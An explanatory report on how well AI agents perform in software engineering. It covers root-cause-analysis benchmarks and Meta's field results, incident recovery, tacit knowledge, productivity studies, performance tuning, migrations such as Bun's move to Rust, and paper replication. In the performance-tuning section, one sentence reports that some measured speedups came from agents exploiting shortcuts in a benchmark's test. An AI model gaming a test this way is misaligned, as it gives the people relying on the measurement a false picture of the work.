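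Newer benchmarks try to exclude faults that nobody would notice. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) started with 9,152 deliberately introduced faults and kept the 1,430 cases that visibly affected users. The best of 11 earlier methods ranked the correct cause first in only 37% of these cases. Bi and colleagues instead built RCAtlas from 90 cases in eight public datasets. An agent's answer counts as correct if its first choice is a root cause.

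### Simple set-ups and hand-built agents

Researchers have designed many agents specifically for root cause analysis, often with fixed stages, written procedures or several models that vote. In October 2026, Bi and colleagues compared five of these with three much simpler set-ups. In the first, a program selects the evidence that changed and the model answers in one reply. In the second, the model writes its own database queries. The third is Codex, the general coding agent, given a short description of the task.

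| Model | One reply | Own queries | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not tested | 86.7% |

On the three cheaper models tested with both kinds of set-up, the simple set-ups averaged 65% to 77% and the hand-built agents averaged 16% to 53%. Statistical methods without a language model scored 6% to 39%, and random guessing would score 5.5%.

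The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older designs. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild three of the five from their papers. The models all date from 2026, whereas many of the fixed procedures were meant for weaker ones. The agent that never read the logs was designed to receive the type of fault with the alert and use it to choose a procedure, but Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have given away part of the answer.

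A separate study, *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), found much the same on different cases. A general agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, solved 44.9% of OpenRCA cases, compared with 31.8% for an agent designed for that benchmark. On RCAEval, the general agent scored 57.4% and the specialised one 1.9%. The advantage depended on the model, since with DeepSeek-V4 the specialised agent did better on OpenRCA (28.0% against 20.2%).

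Restricting what the model can do can also give good results. Wang and colleagues had an ordinary program pick out the unusual measurements first, and did not let the model read the raw data or run code. With two models, this method solved 40.6% to 43.9% of OpenRCA cases, while earlier methods using the same models solved at most 15.2%. It also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens.

Gopal and Krishnan help explain why such different designs can both work. They gave GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence and varied only its instructions. With a fixed five-step procedure, it solved 14.1% of the cases from one deployment of a system. When they added rules for telling that system's faults apart, derived from mistakes on a second deployment, it solved 35.9%. When they instead removed the procedure and added no rules, it solved 22 cases rather than 11, though this difference could be due to chance.

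Knowing how a particular system behaves therefore seems to help more than following a set order of steps. The two deployments had the same layout and the same kinds of fault, so the rules might be useless elsewhere. To write its own rules, a company would also need a record of past incidents with known causes.

### Scores on ITBench-AA

When Artificial Analysis and IBM launched ITBench-AA in May 2026, no model reached 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47%, GPT-5.5 46% and Qwen3.7 Max 42%. Newer models have passed 50%. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns of the listed models, about 13 per incident, but was not among the three highest scorers.

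Longer investigations did not produce better scores at the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns. Models that kept looking tended to add other symptoms, or the tool that had created the fault, to their lists of causes. The scoring penalizes these additions harshly, given that an engineer who gets the true cause and one false lead has only two things to check.

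Results on other benchmarks can differ widely. On *RCA Bench*, from Edge Delta, a company that sells monitoring software, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.967 out of 1, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon get perfect scores. A score therefore means little without details of the cases and the marking. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that even within one benchmark, an average can hide which method works best on a particular system.

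### Where investigations go wrong

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 investigations by nine agents. They worked out the path the fault had taken in each of 500 cases, so they could see where an agent's investigation departed from that path.

Accuracy fell as the cause got further from the service that raised the alarm, but it fell much less with a stronger model. One general agent using Qwen3.5-Plus found 85.5% of causes two steps away and 57.1% of causes five steps away. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same agent found 88.2% and 85.7%.

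Lu and colleagues also read 154 of this agent's failed investigations. Sometimes the agent never looked at the decisive evidence. In 68% of Qwen's failures and 54% of Sonnet's, it claimed that a fault had spread from one service to another without testing that link. Sometimes it found the evidence but misread it. It mistook the most prominent symptom for the cause in 33% of Qwen's failures and 42% of Sonnet's, and took silence as a sign of health in 44% of Qwen's and 30% of Sonnet's. It also held on to early ideas despite evidence against them. Many investigations contained several of these mistakes.

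Huang and colleagues describe an agent that blamed a network error counter because it had jumped the most. That counter was always noisy when the system was busy. The real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose metric had risen much less in absolute terms but from a level near zero.

People also blame the wrong component. An engineer at a large cloud company saw a database's active sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it had not helped. Processor use in one container (an isolated running program) had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting the container ended the incident. The engineer wrote down that session counts can vary under load. Six days later, the engineer used this note to go straight to the faulty container in a similar incident. An agent without such notes starts each incident with general skill but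 no experience of the system.

More tools do not always help. Qwen3.7-Plus named the right service in 82.8% of Luo and colleagues' cases when its tools returned ready-made diagnoses, and in 85.4% when it wrote its own analysis. It took less than half as long with the ready-made diagnoses. But in some cases with additional tools, the agent received a correct diagnosis and then abandoned it after looking at more evidence.

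A correct answer can also rest on a poor explanation. Even when the agents in Lu and colleagues' study named the right service, they described the links between affected services incompletely, with a best average score of 0.67 out of 1. Some benchmarks make the problem worse by comparing the wording of an answer with the official report. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a model blamed failed file uploads on a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The real cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic, but the answer still scored highly because it described the symptom in the right words.

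Simple checks reduce these errors. Lu and colleagues first gave agents an overview of the available data, then made them compare their conclusion with the evidence before answering. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 set-ups tested.

Repeating an investigation may also reveal an unreliable answer. In three runs through the same 90 cases, Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, its scores varied by only about one point. Letting a model reason for longer helped less, adding 2 to 4 points in Bi and colleagues' comparisons and taking 1.5 to 4 times as long.

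### From diagnosis to recovery

Language models identify the faulty service more reliably than they choose how to recover from the failure. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps on 302 staged incidents in a demonstration shop. The best models, which could retrieve extra information, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid recovery in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a method identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, it chose an invalid action 39.5% to 62.0% of the time.

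A model may identify which service is failing and still act on the wrong thing. If a service cannot find the address of another service it needs, restarting it won't help, because the address lookup is still broken. If a bad traffic rule is causing errors, someone has to undo the rule. If a service is short of memory, it may need a higher memory limit, not more copies of an unrelated service.

Qi and colleagues also carried out recoveries in the live shop. Of the 302 actions one Qwen model proposed, 146 were both on the list of valid actions and successful when carried out. This may understate the model's ability, because actions that would have worked but weren't on the list did not count.

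The programmer has the same problem when customers' apps overload her slow database. An agent might correctly identify the database as the cause and then suggest raising the limit so that the service refuses fewer customers. This would remove the symptom she noticed but overload the database further. Before she approves an action, she needs to ask what it would do to the rest of the system and how to undo it.

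### How realistic are the test incidents?

In most of these benchmarks, someone causes a single fault on purpose, and the agent is told roughly when it happened. During a real incident, several teams may have changed something in the same hour, and some of the evidence may be missing. This suggests that benchmark scores overstate how well agents would do in real incidents.

Artificial cases can also be unfairly hard. In *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis*, Traversal argues that some OpenRCA cases lack the evidence to establish the official cause. Traversal sells a competing approach, but Bi and colleagues' screening gives the general complaint some support. They checked 542 cases from eight datasets, including OpenRCA, and 194 failed. In 56 of these, neither a model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault.

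ITBench-AA is designed to be more realistic. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes the benchmark's incidents as written by people and based on real events. But the agent still works from a saved snapshot, so it cannot ask a colleague what changed that morning. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models and set-ups on equal terms, but a company can't use them to predict how often an agent will be right about the company's own systems.

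### Use in real incidents

Companies that sell these agents report large time savings. Datadog says its agent helps teams cut the time to resolve incidents by "up to 95%". That is the best case, and the average could be far lower.

The most detailed figures come from Ghosh and colleagues at Meta, whose agent has supported several thousand incidents. It named the exact cause in 45% of the investigations they could score, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It named the exact cause for 55% of infrastructure and network failures, 40% of failures from faulty code and 25% of failures caused by experiments on users. For experiments, it often lacked records of which users had received which version and when.

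These rates are well below the best results on RCAtlas. The two are not directly comparable, because Meta's agent had to explain how the failure happened, while RCAtlas only requires identifying the component responsible.

In teams that had written their own diagnostic procedures for the agent, engineers brought incidents under control about 52% faster when they used it. In other teams, the reduction in time was between 0% and 10%. Use of the agent was not randomized, so the incidents, the staff or the available data may also have differed.

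A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. Suppose the agent removed all diagnosis time in 60% of incidents and saved nothing in the rest. Diagnosis would then have to make up about 87% of the average total time for that total to fall by 52%. But the total also includes coordinating people and carrying out the recovery, which the agent does not do, so some of the 52% probably comes from other differences between the incidents.

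Meta also ran a fairer comparison on past incidents, using the same Claude model with and without its system. The system raised the score for exact causes by 11 percentage points and cut the average running time by 52%. This is consistent with the success of simple set-ups, because Meta's procedures are only a starting plan, which the agent can change as evidence arrives. They also contain knowledge about Meta's services that a general agent lacks.

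An answer is of little use if it arrives after the engineers have found the cause themselves. Meta's agent took about 15 minutes to finish a typical investigation, and an expert may solve a familiar failure sooner. Meta therefore began running the agent on early warnings, before a problem was serious enough to call an engineer. In matched incidents, its answer was ready about half an hour earlier as a result.

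Engineers still decide how to respond, and the estimated effort they spent before an incident was under control fell by only about 15%. The service's users benefit from the whole reduction in time, but the 15% better measures how much work the agent saves engineers.

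## Work where the gain is small or the task stays hard

A language model may save a programmer little time because she already knows the answer, because the knowledge she needs is tacit, because nobody can easily tell whether the result is good, or because another step limits how fast the work gets done. The programmer with the request limit could run into all four.

Suppose a developer has added limits to three services and now needs one for a fourth. She can write the 20 lines from memory in ten minutes, and it would take about as long to describe the service to a model and check the code it writes. This kind of familiarity probably contributed to the slowdown in METR's first trial.

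Suppose also that a salesperson promised a large customer by phone that it could send 100 requests at once every midnight. A token bucket that holds 20 tokens would refuse most of them. The promise appears nowhere in the code or the documentation, so a model can suggest settings that are sensible in general but wrong for this company.

She may also wonder whether 100 requests a minute is the right limit. A model can suggest a number in seconds, but she will need weeks of ordinary traffic to learn whether the limit protects the service without annoying customers.

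Finally, a colleague has to review her change before it reaches customers, and his queue is three days long. If a model cuts her own work from four hours to one, customers get the change three hours sooner, but they still wait more than three days.

### What Anthropic's staff hand over and keep

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how they used Claude. The best models they had at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Of those surveyed, 55% used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding code and 37% for building new features. Respondents used it less often for high-level design and planning, where they also reported the smallest productivity gains.

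People mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, or dull. They also handed over work outside their expertise if it was not complex, and code whose quality did not matter much, such as a single-use script. One person praised Claude for any task "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

One person rarely used Claude for tasks of less than ten minutes. Another, who described a "cold start problem", knew a lot about how the team's code worked that Claude did not, and found it quicker to do the work than to explain it all. Others kept design decisions for themselves when these depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, though some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking.

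Some people spent much more time on a type of task when they used Claude. They generally said this was because they had to debug and clean up its code, and understand code they had not written. But the extra time was not a loss for a few, who spent it on problems they would once have abandoned or on testing their work more thoroughly.

The respondents work for the company that makes Claude, their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. These are good reasons to distrust the overall gain of 50% they reported. Their accounts of where Claude helped least are easier to believe, because loyalty to the product would lead them to overstate its help.

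Developers with no such tie describe similar habits. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 build an application with their own AI tools. The developers let AI write code but kept the decisions they considered critical, and they said checking took up much of the time they had saved. Of those surveyed, 99.1% had at some point accepted AI code with a subtle bug. That figure does not show how often this happens, and most programmers have probably accepted a colleague's buggy code too.

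### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in detail an agent that lacked the tacit knowledge it needed. The agent had to write a function that set up a document search system inside a larger program. Its function ran without errors but failed every test, even though the agent had all the code the function depended on.

The agent had broken two unwritten rules. The project wrapped every search query in a standard template before converting it into numbers, so documents needed the same template to match the queries. The agent left the template out, which would have made searches worse without causing an error. The function also had to register its language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program looked for it. The agent didn't do this, so those parts would have silently used a different model.

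The agent never looked for either rule, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it knew something was missing. An agent has no reason to search for a rule it doesn't suspect exists, which makes missing tacit knowledge harder to deal with than, say, a default setting that a programmer knows she has forgotten and can look up.

However, both rules had left traces in the code. A very careful reader could have noticed that queries went through a template and that other functions read from the directory. Jiang and colleagues first saw how large the problem was when DeepSeek-V3.2 solved only 19.1% of such tasks, and a newer model might have noticed more. The midnight promise, by contrast, can't be discovered by reading the code.

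One engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said he sometimes has to ask a developer why a piece of code exists, but "the model has no way to ask". Some teams have responded by writing their conventions and past mistakes into files that agents read. Others set up their agents to stop when they lack information, so a developer can find the colleague who has it.

Written instructions help only if people write them well. Latif and colleagues cite a study of 238 agent instruction files that found at least one known type of flaw in more than 99% of them. Teams seldom corrected early flaws. A missing rule is also hard to notice, since the people who wrote the file may know the rule too well to think of writing it down.

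### Code written and software released

If coding makes up 30% of a project and AI halves the coding time, the whole project takes 15% less time (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), so a 100-hour project takes 85 hours. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 70 hours. In general, if coding takes up a fraction *f* of the project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction *f*(1 − 1/*s*).

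This assumes that the other steps take as long as before. If reviewing the AI's code adds 10 hours, the saving falls from 15% to 5%. When many projects run at once, the slowest step can matter even more. If a team already submits as many changes as its reviewers can handle, writing code twice as fast won't let it release more.

The largest study of this effect is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. For most of the estimates, the researchers compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier. They didn't compare adopters with current apparent non-users because many of those probably use AI privately.

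The table shows how much each measure had risen about half a year after adoption. Code completion suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents work alone until they finish a task.

| Measure | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
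| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The combined figures are sums of separate estimates, so they do not describe any one group of developers. Measures closer to finished software rose less. Wordier code may explain part of the large rise in lines, but it does not explain why releases rose so much less than commits. A release can contain more features than before, so the 30% rise in releases may understate the gain.

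Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose the previous stage produces *x* times as much as before and people put in the same effort. With the values that best fit the data for code completion, the standard form of this model gives the growth of the next stage as

(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Code completion multiplied the lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts that developers would change 54% more files, and they changed 51% more. Even unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by only 59%. Applied four more times, for commits, pull requests, projects and releases, the formula predicts 9% more releases, and the measured rise was 10%.

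The researchers chose the values to fit these data, so the close match is not independent evidence for the formula. A better test is to apply the same values to interactive agents. The formula then predicts that developers would change at most 59% more files, but they changed 187% more. This suggests that agents also speed up some of the later stages.

App stores show a similar contrast. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were worse or people had not found them.

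### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

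The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. Compared with colleagues in the same month, developers who used AI at the level typical of April 2026 produced about 46% more than before they adopted it. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at about the same time. It may also come from AI, for example through automated review, but the data can't show how much.

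Pull requests at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. After the target was set, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

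The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because developers can fix a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, and some faults take months to appear.

Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. Older code probably depends more on things that only long-serving staff know, which would fit the other evidence on tacit knowledge. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the effects of age and technology.

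### Making programs faster

Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 2025 lists of hard tasks are poor guides to what is hard today. Performance tuning, or making a working program faster without changing what it does, is a good example. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites two benchmarks from 2025. Agents solved under 5% of the 102 tasks on one, and achieved less than a quarter of human experts' speedups on the other, which had 498 tasks.

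In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 450 tasks from the same two benchmarks, all those where the expert's speedup held up on four types of machine. By the end of April 2026, at least one of ten publicly submitted agents had matched or beaten the expert on 384 of them, or 85%. That is a large change in about a year, even though a single agent would do worse than the best of ten and only 39 of the 450 tasks came from the benchmark where agents had solved under 5%.

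In the more recent *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents 32 scientific programs to speed up, with eight hours for each. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, cutting running time by 67.4% on average and at least doubling the speed of 23 programs. The weakest agent cut running time by 25.5%. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agents with human experts, who might have done better.

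They also found that this work can be difficult because the benefit of one change can depend on another. One change made a program only 1% faster by itself, but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. An agent that tests changes one at a time and drops those that do not help would discard this one. The same code for one program also ran at anywhere from 0.29 to 2.12 times its original speed, depending on how it was built and run.

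Speedups are hard to verify. On a third benchmark, with 140 tasks, Chen and colleagues found that only 11 of the experts' own speedups met the benchmark's standard on every machine, mostly because the improvements were tiny. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that some of the large speedups it measured came from exploiting shortcuts in the test. A programmer who asks an agent to speed up her service should therefore measure the result on her own machines and check that the service still does all of its work.

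### Moving a program to another language

Large migrations, such as rewriting a program in another language, used to take years. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could migrate 20 real projects without help, with between 6 and 30 hours for each. Only 28 of 520 attempts fully succeeded, and 13 of the projects had no successful attempt. The highest score was 47 out of 100, by Claude Opus 5. Agents averaged 31.4 when replacing the tools that build a program, but only 5.6 when rewriting it in another language.

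Many attempts failed narrowly. Of the 340 that actually replaced the old technology, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% (88 attempts) passed all of them. Six other agents then searched those 88 for differences from the original program and found some in 60. Hong and colleagues gave no credit to an attempt that failed even one fixed check. That rule is reasonable for a library that thousands of other programs rely on, but an engineer who got a version that passed 99% of its tests would keep working on it.

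Companies that combine agents with human guidance report much better results. Anthropic (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to move Bun, which he co-founded, from the language Zig to Rust. The agents wrote about a million lines in under two weeks, and the model use cost around $165,000. The new version passed all the existing tests before release, and developers later found and fixed 19 faults that the tests had missed.

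Sumner first worked out detailed translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. The trial revealed two serious problems before the agents could repeat them across 1,448 files. Anthropic says migrations suit agents because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and tests can check whether it does. So a migration often needs little tacit knowledge and is easy to check.

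This is a company's account of its own product, and people seldom write about failed migrations. But other projects have had similar results. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who moved part of Ladybird, a web browser, from C++ to Rust in two weeks instead of the several months he would have needed by hand. He chose what to move and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of small requests. The two versions produced identical output.

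Estimates of the savings from using language models can be much less certain than the finished work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the software company Asana replaced an outdated testing system in two weeks, spending about $12,000 on models and computing. An earlier estimate put the staff cost at $6 million, assuming four engineers worked on it for five years. The Pragmatic Engineer questions that estimate, but even a tenth of it would be $600,000, far more than Asana spent on models and computing.

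### Repeating published research

Agents have also become much better at research code, but it is harder to say how good they are now. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the best agent tested in early 2025 scored 27% at replicating machine learning papers, while people scored 41%. In a separate test based on machine learning competitions, the top agent score rose from 17% to 64% in the sixteen months to February 2026.

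*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce a central result from each of 100 recent papers. The best agent succeeded with 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained models, and with 27% when it had to train the model itself. For papers without released code, the best success rate was 15%.

These figures understate what agents can do, because none of the four used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The strongest overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cut running time by only about half as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *Accelerate Bench*. Salunkhe and colleagues also note that recent models have nearly solved an older benchmark, in which they rerun released code that is known to work.

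Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake (63 of 400 attempts) was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A programmer can reduce this risk by asking an agent to reproduce one small published number before it goes further.

### Are these limits temporary?

The case for thinking so is strong for tasks with a clear test. In about a year, models went from mostly failing at performance tuning to often matching experts. People have also been handing over more of the earlier stages of their work. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of Anthropic staff's Claude Code sessions. The staff called the line between what they hand over and what they keep a "moving target". Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as AI takes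 on later stages.

Agents can also acquire some tacit knowledge. In *PRAXIS*, an agent practises by rewriting a project's existing functions. It compares how its versions and the originals behave, and turns the differences into notes for later tasks. With these notes, agents solved about 17% more tasks than with the best competing method. An agent that learned this way might have discovered the search template by getting it wrong once.

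Others think the most important knowledge will stay with people. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that the reasons for decisions will never be in the code, and that creating useful abstractions of complex systems is "uniquely human". The claim about abstractions is hard to defend when agents are planning million-line migrations. The claim about reasons is stronger, because two companies could have identical code and want different things from it.

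*The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) argues that agents' remaining weaknesses, from debugging to handling unclear requirements, all arise because engineers settle the important questions in conversations that nobody records. This is only partly an argument for a lasting limit, since agents could read these discussions if teams recorded more of them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This division of work does not show whether a model could make the person's decisions well, since people might keep those decisions because they want to make them.

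When an agent lacks knowledge that people have and could share, the obstacle is probably temporary. An agent with access to the company's messages could find the midnight promise, or ask the sales team about it. But if the company has not decided whether keeping that customer is worth slower service for everyone else at midnight, the agent has no answer to find. It can estimate the downsides of each choice and recommend one, but somebody at the company still has to choose, or decide to let the agent choose.
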